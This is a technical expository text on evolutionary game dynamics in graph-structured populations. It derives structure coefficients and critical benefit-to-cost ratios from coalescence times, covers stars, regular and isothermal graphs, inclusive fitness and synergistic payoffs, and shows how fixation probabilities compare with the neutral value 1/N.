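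On a regular graph every π_i is 1/N, so the remeeting times add up to N². A two-step walk returns to its start with probability 1/k. The identities then give

t₁ = N − 1, t₂ = N − 2 and t₃ = N + N/k − 3,

and hence

r = k(N − 2)/(N − 2k) and σ = ((k + 1)N − 4k)/((k − 1)N).

As N grows, r approaches k, as in the rule of Ohtsuki and colleagues. In a population of 100 where each individual has four neighbours, r is 4.26 and σ is 1.61. With 20 neighbours, r rises to 32.7, and with 50 it is infinite. When everyone neighbours everyone else, k = N − 1 and σ falls to the well-mixed value (N − 2)/N.

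The formula for r is older than the coalescence method. According to *Fixation probabilities for any configuration of two strategies on regular graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016), Taylor, Day and Wild proved it in 2007 for a class of highly symmetric graphs, and Chen extended it to all regular graphs in 2013.

### Why σ is positive

Under death-birth updating, σ is never negative on a graph with at least three vertices, although the 2009 theorem does not rule out negative values. The proof requires showing that the numerator and denominator of σ are both positive.

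Let p_i be the probability that a two-step walk from vertex i returns to i. If no vertex is its own neighbour, the denominator t₁ + t₂ − t₃ equals Σ_i π_i τ_i⁺ (1 − p_i) by the identities above. This sum is positive unless every two-step walk returns to its start, which happens only when the graph has two vertices.

The numerator is

−t₁ + t₂ + t₃ = Σ_i π_i τ_i⁺ (1 + p_i) − 4.

Allen and colleagues show that 1 + p_i ≥ 4π_i by fixing the edges at i and varying all the others. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a shorter proof. It implies that p_i ≥ π_i/(1 − π_i), so 1 + p_i ≥ 1/(1 − π_i), which is at least 4π_i because π_i(1 − π_i) cannot exceed 1/4. The sum is therefore at least 4Σ_i π_i² τ_i⁺, which equals 4 by the second identity. However, 1 + p_i = 4π_i only if every edge of the graph touches i. This cannot hold for every vertex when there are more than two, so the sum exceeds 4 and the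 numerator is positive.

A positive σ also means that r is either above 1 or below −1, so no graph can make selection favour a donation that costs more than it gives. Because r can be arbitrarily close to 1, selection can favour almost every donation that gives more than it costs. Allen and colleagues did not know whether σ can be arbitrarily close to 0.

### Stars, and what a few extra edges do

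On a star, a random walk alternates between the hub and the leaves. A walk of one or three steps therefore has one end at the hub and the other at a leaf, and each hub-leaf pair is equally likely in both cases. So t₃ = t₁, which makes r infinite and σ equal to 1.

Benefits do not matter here because of the update rule. When a leaf dies, the hub replaces it regardless of payoffs. When the hub dies, the leaves compete to replace it, but the hub was every leaf's only partner, so either all of them received the same benefit from it or none did. A cooperating leaf's payoff is therefore lower than a defecting leaf's by exactly γ. Cooperation can still win in other games, such as the snowdrift game when β exceeds 3γ/2.

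Joining two stars by an edge between their hubs changes the outcome. If each star has n leaves,

r = (n + 1)²(10n² + 17n + 5) / [n(4n³ + 12n² + 11n + 5)],

which approaches 5/2 as n grows. With one leaf per star the graph is the path of four, and the formula correctly gives 4. The extra edge helps because the hubs now compete with each other's leaves. A hub whose own leaves cooperate earns more than the members of a defecting star, so it has an advantage when the other hub dies.

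A "ceiling fan" is a star whose leaves are joined in pairs. With n leaves (n even), r = 4(6n − 7)/(3n − 16). For two leaves, the fan is a triangle and r is −2. The value is −17 for four leaves and 58 for six, and approaches 8 as n grows.

| Graph | Critical ratio r | σ |
|---|---|---|
| Triangle | −2 | 1/3 |
| Star | infinite | 1 |
| Ceiling fan, many leaves | 8 | 9/7 |
| Path of four | 4 | 5/3 |
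| Two stars joined at the hubs, many leaves | 5/2 | 7/3 |
| Many such stars, all hubs joined to each other | 3/2 | 5 |

Selection favours stag over hare on the last three of these graphs but not on the first three.

Later work still uses these graphs as test cases. *Conjoining uncooperative societies facilitates evolution of cooperation* (2018) sets up the coalescence equations for joined communities more generally. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* (2026) computes critical ratios on ceiling fans and conjoined stars for players who move between games with different benefits.

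### Strong ties and return probabilities

The calculation is simpler for large graphs on which no vertex has too much weight, because r is then close to 1/p̄, where p̄ is a weighted average of the return probabilities p_i. If i picks a partner at random and that partner does the same, p_i is the chance that the partner picks i. It is 1/k on an unweighted regular graph of degree k, and close to 1 if everyone has one dominant partner.

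Suppose that each individual in a large population has one edge of weight w and k edges of weight 1. Then r = (w + k)²/(w² + k). With k = 3 and w = 1, each individual has four equally weighted neighbours and r is 4. Raising w to 10 lowers r to 1.64, although each individual still has four neighbours.

Dividing a population into small islands has a similar effect. When 100 individuals are split equally among islands with very weak links between them, r is 2,401 for two islands and 10.8 for ten, and it approaches 1 for fifty islands of two individuals each.

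### Results for many graphs at once

Allen and colleagues computed r for 1.3 million unweighted random graphs with 100 to 150 vertices, drawn from ten standard models. The critical ratio was positive for 71% of them, so on these graphs selection favours cooperation if the benefit is large enough. That percentage depends on the models and the ranges of settings chosen for them, so it does not estimate what share of real populations can support cooperation.

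More neighbours generally made cooperation harder. Every positive r was larger than the average number of neighbours, but this is not true of all graphs, since the cluster of joined stars has an r of 3/2 and an average of about two neighbours. An earlier approximation replaced r with the average number of neighbours of a random individual's random neighbour. This worked reasonably well for many graphs but left considerable variation in r unexplained.

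They also computed the ratio for every connected unweighted graph with up to seven vertices. It is positive for only one of the six graphs with four vertices, the path, and for 400 of the 853 with seven. Some pairs of six-vertex graphs have different ratios even though their vertices have the same numbers of neighbours (3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1, for instance), so no formula based only on neighbour counts can be exact.

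For real networks, σ depends on what counts as an edge. In a social network of 5,253 people from the Framingham Heart Study, r is 7.96 and σ is about 1.29. In a Facebook network of 4,039 people with 43.7 neighbours on average, r is 48.5 and σ is about 1.04, close to the value for a large well-mixed population. Networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses also look well mixed if every observed association counts equally, but giving preferred companions more weight makes cooperation possible.

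Meeting times used to be slow to compute for large networks. A graph with 100 vertices has 4,950 pairs of vertices, and one with 5,000 has about 12.5 million. Solving the equations by ordinary elimination takes on the order of N⁶ operations for a graph with N vertices, and even with faster approximate methods the Framingham network took around three and a half hours. *Meeting times on graphs in near-cubic time* (2026) presents an exact algorithm that needs on the order of N⁴ operations. On a laptop, the algorithm found all the meeting times for each of eight Facebook networks in three seconds to about three minutes. The calculation is needed only once per graph, since the payoffs enter afterwards.

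### Isothermal graphs and birth-death updating

A graph is isothermal if the edge weights add up to the same total at every vertex. Regular graphs are the simplest case, but the number of neighbours can vary widely if individuals with more neighbours have weaker ties to each. Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019), in *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, showed that under death-birth updating, σ for an isothermal graph is given by the regular-graph formula with k replaced by an "effective degree". The effective degree is N² divided by Σ_i τ_i⁺ p_i, a harmonic average that depends most on the individuals with the fewest effective contacts. For example, if a large ring is weakly linked to an equally large, fully connected group, the effective degree is 4, even though the average number of neighbours grows without limit as the two groups get larger.

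Under birth-death updating, none of this structure matters. The relevant competitor is one step away, not two, while the coalescence times stay the same, because the two rules share the same neutral drift on every isothermal graph, not just on regular ones. The condition for cooperation becomes

−γt₁ + β(t₂ − t₁) > 0.

Since t₁ = N − 1 and t₂ = N − 2, the condition becomes −γ(N − 1) − β > 0, which is false for every positive benefit and cost. A larger benefit makes the left side more negative. The structure coefficient is σ = (N − 2)/N, the same as in a well-mixed population.

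On graphs without the isothermal property, σ under birth-death updating depends on the graph. The coalescence method still applies, with each vertex weighted by the reciprocal of its total edge weight and with different jump rates for the walkers. In 2019 it was an open question whether birth-death updating could favour cooperation on any such graph.

### Starting from more than one mutant

The coefficients so far describe a single mutant at a random vertex. Chen and colleagues found a coefficient for any starting arrangement on a regular graph. They compare the probability that A takes over from a given arrangement with the probability that B takes over from the same arrangement with every A and B swapped. A has the higher probability when σa + b > c + σd, where σ depends on the arrangement.

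Let x be the initial frequency of A. Let h₁ be the probability that a random individual is an A and a random neighbour of it is a B, and let h₂ be the same probability for the two ends of a two-step walk. Under death-birth updating,

σ = [N(1 + 1/k)x(1 − x) − 2h₁ − h₂] / [N(1 − 1/k)x(1 − x) + h₂].

For a single A this reduces to the formula for regular graphs. It requires only counting edges and two-step paths, with no linear system to solve.

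On a ring of six, a single cooperator gives σ = 5/3 and a critical ratio of r = 4. Adding a second cooperator next to the first raises σ to 1.8 and lowers r to 3.5. Adding it on the opposite side instead lowers σ to 1.4 and raises r to 6, so an extra cooperator can make the condition for cooperation harder to meet. If the two are placed at random, r is again 4. Chen had shown that, under random placement, r does not depend on the number of cooperators on any regular graph. The effect of placement fades in large populations, where r approaches k for every arrangement. Under birth-death updating, selection opposes cooperation on regular graphs from every mixed starting arrangement.

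Richter (2019), in *Evolution of Cooperation for Multiple Mutant Configurations on All Regular Graphs*, calculated the structure coefficient for every regular graph with N = 6 to 14 vertices and between 3 and N − 3 neighbours per vertex. The coefficient was highest when each vertex had three neighbours and, in nearly all cases, when the numbers of cooperators and defectors were equal or nearly equal. The graphs with the highest values consisted of densely connected blocks joined through one or two vertices, so a cluster of cooperators could fill a block before spreading further.

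For graphs that are not regular, *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection* (2019) gives the first-order fixation probability of cooperators from any starting arrangement under death-birth updating. The linear equations depend on the starting arrangement, so each new arrangement requires solving them again. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) uses this kind of expansion, and the degree-weighted frequency of the initial cooperators sets its neutral baseline.

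## Why do the two tests agree when gains from switching are equal?

For the donation game, the coalescence method gives the fixation probability to first order in δ, so it can be used for both the neutral test and the relative one. The two tests always agree in this game, as in every other game with equal gains from switching (Δ = 0). The phrase comes from Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, who used it in 1990 in work on repeated games between players who react to each other's previous move.

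### Every additive game is a donation game plus a constant

The first section showed that payoffs are additive when Δ = 0. The converse also holds. If a payoff has the form g(own strategy) + h(partner's strategy), then a + d and b + c both equal g(A) + g(B) + h(A) + h(B), so Δ = 0.

Now let β = c − d and γ = d − b. When Δ = 0, the four payoffs are

| | against A | against B |
|---|---|---|
| A earns | β − γ + d | −γ + d |
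| B earns | β + d | d |

This is the donation game with d added to every entry. β is what a partner gains when a player uses A, and γ is what the player gives up by using it. Either can be negative. If β is negative and γ is positive, using A is spite. If γ is negative, using A directly benefits the player, and it also harms the partner if β is negative.

### Adding a constant changes nothing at first order

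Like the slope of ⟨x⟩, the slope of ρ_A at δ = 0 is a weighted sum of the four payoffs. If all four payoffs are equal, evolution is neutral, so the slope is zero. Adding a constant to every payoff in any game therefore does not change the slope.

Allen and colleagues reach the same conclusion for death-birth updating from the competition for a vacancy, because a constant raises every competitor's payoff equally.

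The constant does matter at higher orders in δ. If everyone earns m more, the reproductive rate 1 + δ(f + m) equals (1 + δm)(1 + δ′f), where δ′ = δ/(1 + δm). Only ratios of rates affect who reproduces, so adding m has the same effect as changing the strength of selection from δ to δ′. With δ = 0.1 and m = 10, the strength of selection is halved. For small δ, the difference between δ′ and δ is of order δ², so it does not affect the slope at δ = 0.

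### The same game from the defector's side

Allen and colleagues use this freedom to get a defector's fixation probability from a cooperator's. The table shows the donation game from the mutant's point of view, first for a lone cooperator and then for a lone defector.

| | Mutant against mutant | Mutant against resident | Resident against mutant | Resident against resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
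| Mutant cooperates | β − γ | −γ | β | 0 |
| Mutant defects | 0 | β | −γ | β − γ |
| Mutant defects, after subtracting β − γ | γ − β | γ | −β | 0 |

The last row is the first row with the signs of β and γ reversed. To first order, a defector among cooperators is a "donor" whose benefit is −β and whose cost is −γ. The coalescence times depend only on the graph, so the previous section's formula for ρ_C also gives ρ_D once both signs are changed:

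ρ_D = 1/N − (δ/2N) × [−γt₂ + β(t₃ − t₁)] + terms of order δ².

In ρ_C the first-order term has the opposite sign, so to first order the two probabilities lie at equal distances on opposite sides of 1/N. Since every additive game is a donation game plus a constant, the same is true of ρ_A and ρ_B whenever Δ = 0. If σa + b > c + σd, then ρ_A > ρ_B, and the larger of the two must be the one above 1/N:

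ρ_A > 1/N > ρ_B.

If the inequality is reversed, both of these are reversed too. The argument also works for birth-death updating, because it requires only a slope that is linear in the payoffs and a rule that treats the two strategies alike.

When Δ = 0, the average frequency ⟨x⟩ also determines the result of the neutral test. The slopes of the two fixation probabilities then satisfy s_B = −s_A, so the first-order shift in ⟨x⟩ is δNs_A/2, which has the same sign as s_A.

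### A numerical example

The path of four vertices from the previous section has σ = 5/3, t₂ = 32/21 and t₃ − t₁ = 8/21. If a = 7, b = 1, c = 8 and d = 2, then a + d and b + c both equal 9, so the game is additive, with β = 6, γ = 1 and a constant of 2.

The relative test compares σa + b, which is 38/3, with c + σd, which is 34/3. A passes. The slope of ρ_A is

(1/8) × (−32/21 + 6 × 8/21) = 2/21,

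and the slope of ρ_B is −2/21. With δ = 0.01, ρ_A is about 0.2510 and ρ_B about 0.2490, on either side of the neutral 0.25.

The path is small enough to solve exactly at stronger selection. With δ = 0.1, ρ_A is 0.2559, which is 0.0059 above neutral, and ρ_B is 0.2433, which is 0.0067 below. The symmetry is no longer exact, but selection still favours A by both tests.

### Why additive payoffs need only pairs

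The donation game required coalescence times only for pairs of individuals. To see where a third individual would enter, suppose that vertex 3 of the path competes with vertex 1 for the vacancy at vertex 2. The calculation multiplies s₁, which indicates whether vertex 1 holds an A, by the payoff at vertex 3. In an additive game, each term in that payoff depends on the strategy of either vertex 3 or one of its neighbours, so each product involves at most two individuals. If Δ is not zero, the payoff also contains Δs₃s₄. Multiplying this term by s₁ gives a product, s₁s₃s₄, that depends on whether three individuals are all A.

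Δ multiplies every such triple. *Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* gives a condition for ρ_C > 1/N in a general game. Only one term in that condition involves three lineages, and its coefficient is −Δ in the present notation. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* uses the donation game, and its first-order fixation probability depends only on pairs.

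This is also why additivity matters to inclusive fitness theory. W. D. Hamilton introduced inclusive fitness in 1964 to credit the effects of a social behaviour to the individual who performs it. The calculation adds the actor's effect on its own reproduction to its effects on everyone else's, each weighted by the recipient's relatedness to the actor, so it requires a definite contribution from each individual to every other. Allen and colleagues show that such contributions exist in the donation game on any graph. In a general game, fitness contains products of different players' strategies, which cannot be credited to any single actor.

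Taylor, Day and Wild connected this method to fixation in *From inclusive fitness to fixation probability in homogeneous structured populations* (2007). Their population is homogeneous, meaning it looks the same from every position. They suppose that allele A slightly changes a behaviour and expand an individual's fitness to first order in that change. Each term of the expansion is one partner's effect multiplied by a genetic covariance between two individuals.

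A standard shortcut is to compute this covariance from the probability that two individuals are identical by descent, meaning they share an ancestor and no mutation has separated them since. The shortcut can fail when applied to a small population at a single moment. Taylor and colleagues fixed this by averaging over all the states the population passes through, weighted by the time it spends in each. They proved that, for small additive effects, the resulting inclusive fitness effect agrees with relative fixation probability.

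*Evolutionary dynamics on graphs: Efficient method for weak selection* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2009) compares inclusive fitness analysis with pair approximation, the method behind the 2006 benefit-to-cost rule. Pair approximation estimates triples from pairs by assuming that the strategies of a player's neighbours are independent of each other once the player's own strategy is known. It can therefore handle games with any Δ, but it is exact only for infinitely large regular graphs without loops. Inclusive fitness analysis is exact in finite populations with loops, but it requires equal gains from switching and a suitably homogeneous regular graph, so neither method covers a general game on an irregular network.

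They instead measured the numbers of AA, AB and BB edges in simulations of neutral drift and built an approximate model of selection from these counts. They tested it on the donation game with 100 individuals and an average of four neighbours, using ten million simulation runs per estimate. The model predicted ρ_C better than pair approximation did, and it stayed accurate at higher selection strengths on regular graphs than on scale-free ones.

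### Can inclusive fitness handle synergy?

*Inclusive and personal fitness in synergistic evolutionary games on graphs* (Taylor, 2013) extended the accounting to games with a nonzero Δ. Subtracting d from every payoff turns any two-strategy game into a donation game with a bonus of Δ for each A player whose partner is also A. Here β and γ need not be a benefit and a cost. In the hawk-dove game, two doves share a resource and earn v each, a hawk takes 2v from a dove, and two hawks fight and earn v − k each. If A is dove, then β = v + k, γ = v − k and Δ = −k.

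Taylor treats the two A players who create the bonus as a joint actor and defines the relatedness of a pair to a third individual. This requires the probability that three individuals are all identical by descent. For a ring of four under birth-death updating with a small mutation rate u, the probability of identity is 1 − 3u for two neighbours, 1 − 4u for two individuals on opposite sides and 1 − 5u for any three. The inclusive fitness effect comes to

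u × (−2β − 6γ + 2Δ).

A is therefore favoured if Δ > β + 3γ. The structure coefficient theorem gives the same condition when σ = (N − 2)/N = 1/2.

The weight on Δ in this formula is 2, halfway between the weights on β and −γ, which are −2 and 6. Taylor (2017) explains in *Inclusive fitness in finite populations* that this always happens when mutation is rare, so the triple calculation is unnecessary. The synergistic game therefore has the same inclusive fitness effect as an additive game with benefit β + Δ/2 and cost γ − Δ/2. These are the β′ and γ′ derived from the structure coefficient theorem in the second section.

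His informal argument compares expected payoffs. Let G be the probability that a player and its partner are identical by descent. If mutation is rare, a population that contains both strategies almost always descends from one A ancestor and one B ancestor, so two A players are identical by descent. In the synergistic game, an A player expects G(β + Δ) − γ and a B player expects (1 − G)β. Replacing the game with its additive equivalent raises both expectations by (1 − G)Δ/2, so the difference between them does not change.

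The argument fails if new A players often arrive from separate sources. In a large population of islands with n individuals each, migration at rate m and birth-death updating within each island, Taylor gives the inclusive fitness effect as approximately

−γ + Δ/2 + (p − 1/2) × Δ × nm/(nm + 2(1 − m)),

where p is the frequency of A among immigrants. Suppose that n = 10 and all immigrants are B. With m = 0.001 the total weight on Δ is close to 1/2, but with m = 0.1 it is 0.32. It is exactly 1/2 at any migration rate if p = 1/2.

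On irregular graphs, an inclusive fitness calculation can give the wrong threshold even when payoffs are additive. For the three-vertex line under birth-death updating with summed payoffs, Taylor finds that inclusive fitness, weighted by each vertex's neutral fixation probability, favours spite if the harm exceeds 21/11 of the cost. The true threshold for the relative test is 5/3. The error arises because the calculation leaves out how selection in an all-A population affects where new mutants land. Under death-birth updating, the error disappears.

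### Is additivity a harmless approximation?

Assuming additivity doesn't change the result of the relative test, as long as the additive game has the benefit β′ and cost γ′ and mutation is rare or unbiased. It can change the result of the neutral test, because the additive game always has ρ_A and ρ_B on opposite sides of 1/N, while the original game may have both on the same side. Relabelling the strategies leaves Δ unchanged, so the term with three individuals contributes equally to both slopes and cancels only when one slope is subtracted from the other.

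Defenders of additivity have a more general argument, which is that weak selection makes synergy negligible. Whether this is right depends on what is weak. Wild and Traulsen (2007), in *The different limits of weak selection and the evolutionary dynamics of finite populations*, distinguished two cases. Payoffs may contribute little to reproduction, as when δ is small. Alternatively, the two strategies may be nearly the same. (Biologists often call the second case "δ-weak selection", using δ for the difference between the strategies.)

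Suppose each player invests some amount in a joint project, and a player who invests x with a partner who invests y earns 3y − x + 2xy. If A invests ε and B invests nothing, then γ = ε, β = 3ε and Δ = 2ε².

| | γ | β | Δ | Δ/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A invests 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| A invests 1, all payoffs divided by 10 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| A invests 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

Dividing the payoffs by ten shrinks Δ, β and γ equally, so synergy matters as much as before. Taylor likewise notes that small payoffs allow a linear sum over interactions but do not make fitness additive in the players' genotypes. Fitness does become additive as the strategies get closer together, because Δ shrinks with the square of the difference between them, while β and γ shrink only in proportion to it.

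This is a good defence of additivity for traits that evolve by small steps, such as the amount of a substance that a cell secretes. But even for these traits, it fails close to the threshold where the first-order effects of β and γ cancel, because terms of order ε² then determine the outcome. It does not apply when the alternatives are distinct, as when a driver either shovels snow or stays in the car.

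Letting players randomise would make the alternatives continuous, but it would also change the question. In the stag and hare game, suppose residents hunt stag with probability q and a mutant does so with probability q + ε. For small ε, the mutant loses (2 − 3q)ε and its partner gains (1 + 3q)ε. The interaction term is only 3ε², so the two tests agree unless q is very close to the threshold.

At q = 1/2, the benefit is 2.5ε and the cost is 0.5ε, the same ratio as β′ to γ′ in the original game. On the path of four, the benefit must exceed four times the cost, so selection favours slightly more stag hunting if q is above 7/15 and slightly less if q is below it. Selection would therefore oppose a small move towards stag in a population that hunts only hare, even though stag passes the relative test against hare on this graph.

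## What does the condition leave undecided when gains from switching are unequal?

On the path of four vertices, stag beats hare by the relative test, which means that stag has the higher fixation probability. This does not show whether a lone stag hunter takes over more often than a neutral mutant, which does so with probability 1/N. Allen and colleagues warned about this limit of the theorem. Comparing stag's fixation probability with 1/N requires one more number from the graph, which depends on the ancestry of three individuals, whereas σ depends only on that of pairs.

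### Where the relabelling argument fails

In an additive game, relabelling the strategies shows that the slopes of ρ_A and ρ_B at δ = 0 are equal and opposite. We can see what a nonzero Δ changes by splitting the payoffs into two games. The first is the additive game with the same a − d and b − c. The second is a matching game, in which a player gets Δ/4 if its partner uses the same strategy and −Δ/4 otherwise. For stag and hare, where Δ = 3, the split is as follows.

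| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag and hare | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Additive part | 3.25 | 0.75 | 3.75 | 1.25 |
| Matching part | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.75 | 0.75 |

Swapping the names leaves the matching game exactly as it was. A lone A among Bs and a lone B among As are in the same position in it, so it shifts both fixation probabilities by the same amount in the same direction. Slopes are weighted sums of payoffs, so the contributions of the two parts add up:

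slope of ρ_A = g + h and slope of ρ_B = −g + h,

where g comes from the additive part and h from the matching part.

The relative test subtracts one slope from the other, which removes h, but the neutral test depends on the sign of g + h. When h is larger than g in size, both strategies have fixation probabilities above 1/N if h is positive and below 1/N if h is negative. The structure coefficient gives only the sign of g, so the neutral test requires a second coefficient that measures how strongly the graph responds to matching.

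This split requires only a slope that is linear in the payoffs and a rule that treats the strategies alike, so it also holds for birth-death updating, but the value of h depends on the update rule.

### Why a product of two strategies brings in a third lineage

Alex McAvoy and Benjamin Allen worked out the general theory in *Fixation probabilities in evolutionary dynamics under weak selection*. Their theorem covers any population of fixed size in which each step replaces some individuals with the offspring of others, as long as the replacement probabilities vary smoothly with δ and at least one individual's descendants can take over the whole population.

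As before, s_i is 1 if individual i is an A and 0 if it is a B, and π_i is the neutral fixation probability of a mutant at i. When j's offspring replaces i, the weighted frequency of A, Σ_i π_i s_i, changes by π_i(s_j − s_i). To first order, selection changes the probability of this replacement by a sum of terms, each a number times the product of the s values in some group of individuals. That product is 1 if everyone in the group is an A and 0 otherwise.

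McAvoy and Allen define the degree of the process as the size of the largest group that appears in these terms. Multiplying a term by s_j − s_i can add one individual to its group, so a process of degree D requires statistics on groups of up to D + 1 individuals.

In a game, the degree is generally the degree of the payoff function. It is 1 for additive payoffs and 2 when the payoffs contain the product in the interaction term. These give the pairs and triples of the previous section.

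The statistic for each group is the expected time during which all its members are type A under neutral drift. As with pairs, the members can all be type A only once their lineages have merged, so the statistic for a triple depends on how long three lineages take to merge.

The third lineage also makes the calculation longer. A graph with 100 vertices has 161,700 triples, about 33 times as many as it has pairs. With ordinary elimination, the work grows as N⁹ instead of N⁶, so doubling the population multiplies the work by 512 instead of 64.

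### The formula for any two-strategy game

*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* applies this theorem to any two-strategy game under death-birth updating with averaged payoffs. In the formula, one unit of time is N death-birth steps, during which each lineage jumps once on average.

Let η_ij be the expected time for lineages from i and j to meet. Two lineages make two jumps per unit of time, so η_ij is half the coalescence time τ_ij, which counts jumps. Let η_ijk be the expected time until lineages from i, j and k have all merged into one. Three lineages make three jumps per unit of time, so if the three vertices are different,

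η_ijk = 1/3 + (1/3) Σ_l (p_il η_ljk + p_jl η_ilk + p_kl η_ijl).

When a lineage lands on another, the two continue as one, and the corresponding pair time replaces the three-lineage time.

The formula needs four averages of these times. Three of them, η₁, η₂ and η₃, are the mean pair times between the ends of walks of one, two and three steps, so each η_n is half of t_n. The remaining one, Λ₂, is the mean three-lineage time when i is chosen with probability π_i, two random steps lead from i to j, and one more step leads from j to k. To first order,

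ρ_A = 1/N + (δ/N) × [(b − d)η₂ + (c − d)(η₃ − η₁) + Δ(Λ₂ − η₁)].

The terms in b − d and c − d are those of the donation game, with b − d = −γ and c − d = β. The remaining term comes from the bonus Δ that each A player earns when its partner is also an A.

The term in Δ compares how often two competitors, at i and j, receive the bonus. An A at i receives it when its neighbour is also an A, which involves two lineages that take η₁ to merge on average. The competitor at j receives it when j and its neighbour k are both As. This counts against A's spread from i only while i is also an A, so it involves three lineages, which take Λ₂ to merge. Slower merging means less time spent as As together, so the individual at i has an advantage of Λ₂ − η₁.

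### Subtracting and adding the two probabilities

Swapping the names of the strategies exchanges a with d and b with c. It changes neither Δ nor any of the times, so to first order

ρ_B = 1/N + (δ/N) × [(c − a)η₂ + (b − a)(η₃ − η₁) + Δ(Λ₂ − η₁)].

Subtracting this from ρ_A removes the three-lineage term. Let

K = η₁ + η₂ − η₃ and M = σa + b − c − σd.

Because σ = (−η₁ + η₂ + η₃)/K, the difference is

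ρ_A − ρ_B = (δ/N) × KM.

K is half the denominator in the earlier formula for σ. That denominator is positive on every graph with at least three vertices, so the sign of M determines the result of the relative test, as the structure coefficient theorem requires.

Adding the two deviations from 1/N gives

(ρ_A − 1/N) + (ρ_B − 1/N) = (δ/N) × Δ(2Λ₂ − η₁ − η₂ − η₃).

The bracket can be understood from how three lineages merge. Two of them meet, and later the third joins them. One pair therefore meets at the first of these times and the other two pairs meet at the last, so the three pair times always add up to the first meeting time plus twice the last.

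In the average that defines Λ₂, i and j are two steps apart, j and k are one step apart, and i and k are three steps apart. If m is the mean time to the first meeting, then

η₁ + η₂ + η₃ = m + 2Λ₂,

and the sum of the two deviations is −δΔm/N. Combining the sum with the difference gives both fixation probabilities to first order:

ρ_A = 1/N + (δ/2N) × (KM − mΔ)

ρ_B = 1/N − (δ/2N) × (KM + mΔ).

If two of the three lineages start at the same vertex, their first meeting time is zero. But on any connected graph with at least three vertices, the three starting vertices are sometimes all different, because the walk can go from one neighbour of a vertex to another and then back to that vertex. So m is positive, which means that a positive Δ always lowers both fixation probabilities and a negative Δ raises both. These results and the formula they come from hold for death-birth updating with averaged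 payoffs.

### Why matching is bad for a mutant

In the matching game, M is zero, so the game's whole effect comes from mΔ. When Δ is positive, players do better with partners of their own type. A mutant starts with no such partners, which puts it at a disadvantage, and m measures how long that disadvantage lasts.

Suppose that i is an A descended from the original mutant. A neighbour of i is a B exactly when its lineage has not merged with i's, and the two lineages stay separate for η₁ on average. The lineages of the competitor at j and its neighbour k also stay separate for η₁ on average. For part of that time, lasting m on average, i's lineage is separate from both of theirs. In that case neither j nor k descends from the mutant, so both are Bs and their strategies match.

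Over the whole process, the mutant's descendants therefore spend more time in mismatched pairs than their competitors do. The same reasoning applies to a lone B among As, so both fixation probabilities fall.

### The relative test as the length of a family tree

McAvoy and Allen derive the relative test differently, in a way that also explains why the test needs no three-lineage times. They trace a group of individuals back to the start of the process and count the separate lineages that remain. If the process began with a single A mutant, the group is all A only if one lineage remains and it leads to the mutant. If the process began with a single B mutant, the group is all A unless one of its lineages leads to the mutant, which happens with probability equal to the number of lineages divided by N.

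The neutral test for A uses only the process that begins with a lone A, so it depends on the time back to the common ancestor. The relative test uses both processes and weights each moment by the number of separate lineages, until one remains. These weights add up to the combined length of all the branches in the group's family tree.

With three individuals, the tree has three branches until the first meeting and two from then until the last. Its total length is three times the first meeting time plus twice the remaining time, which equals the first meeting time plus twice the last. The three pair times add up to the same total, so the tree's length can be calculated from pairs.

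*Effects of Stochastic Games on Evolutionary Dynamics in Structured Populations* reports this equality for the averages behind Λ₂ and mentions an extension to walks of other lengths, but leaves its proof for later work. The argument about first and last meetings also proves the extension, because it holds for each set of three starting vertices separately.

### What the signs of M and Δ settle

Calculating M already requires the payoffs, so Δ can be calculated from them without further analysis of the graph. The sign of Δ determines one of the two comparisons with 1/N.

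| M | Δ | Settled | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | ρ_B < 1/N | whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N |
| positive | negative | ρ_A > 1/N | whether ρ_B exceeds 1/N |
| negative | positive | ρ_A < 1/N | whether ρ_B exceeds 1/N |
| negative | negative | ρ_B > 1/N | whether ρ_A exceeds 1/N |

In a coordination game, Δ is always positive, so the strategy with the lower fixation probability is less likely to fix than a neutral mutant, whose probability is 1/N. The other strategy may also be below 1/N. In the snowdrift game, Δ is always negative, so the strategy with the higher fixation probability is above 1/N, and the other may be too. If M is zero, the two fixation probabilities are equal to first order. Both are below 1/N when Δ is positive and above it when Δ is negative.

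The condition σa + b > c + σd doesn't settle either comparison unless Δ is also known. Adding the same amount to a and d leaves M unchanged but raises Δ by twice that amount, so games with the same M can have any Δ. The next table applies this change to the additive game from the previous section, on the path of four. M is 4/3 in all three games.

| a, b, c, d | Δ | Slope of ρ_A | Slope of ρ_B | Compared with 1/4 |
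|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 1, 8, 2 | 0 | 0.095 | −0.095 | A above, B below |
| 10, 1, 8, 5 | 6 | −0.021 | −0.211 | both below |
| 4, 1, 8, −1 | −6 | 0.211 | 0.021 | both above |

The slopes differ by 0.190 in every row, so the relative test gives the same result for all of these games. A positive M means that ρ_A > ρ_B, which rules out only the case ρ_A ≤ 1/N ≤ ρ_B.

In the second game, the payoff for two As (a) rises from 7 to 10, and the payoff for two Bs (d) also rises by 3. The higher d hurts a new A mutant more than the higher a helps it, because the mutant mostly meets Bs, and those Bs mostly meet each other.

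### The second coefficient

Let κ = m/K. The neutral test for A is then

M > κΔ,

and B passes its own neutral test when −M > κΔ. Written out in payoffs, the test for A is

(σ − κ)a + (1 + κ)b > (1 − κ)c + (σ + κ)d.

Compared with the relative test, payoffs earned against B (b and d) count for more and those earned against A (a and c) count for less, because the mutant, A, is rare for much of the time before it takes over or dies out.

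In a large well-mixed population, σ approaches 1 and κ approaches 1/3, so the test becomes a + 2b > c + 2d. For coordination games this is the 1/3 rule, which *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) derives for such populations. Under this rule, A is more likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant if the frequency of A at which both strategies earn the same payoff is below one third.

The coefficient κ has simple limits. From the definitions,

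K − m = 2(Λ₂ − η₃) and σK − m = 2(Λ₂ − η₁).

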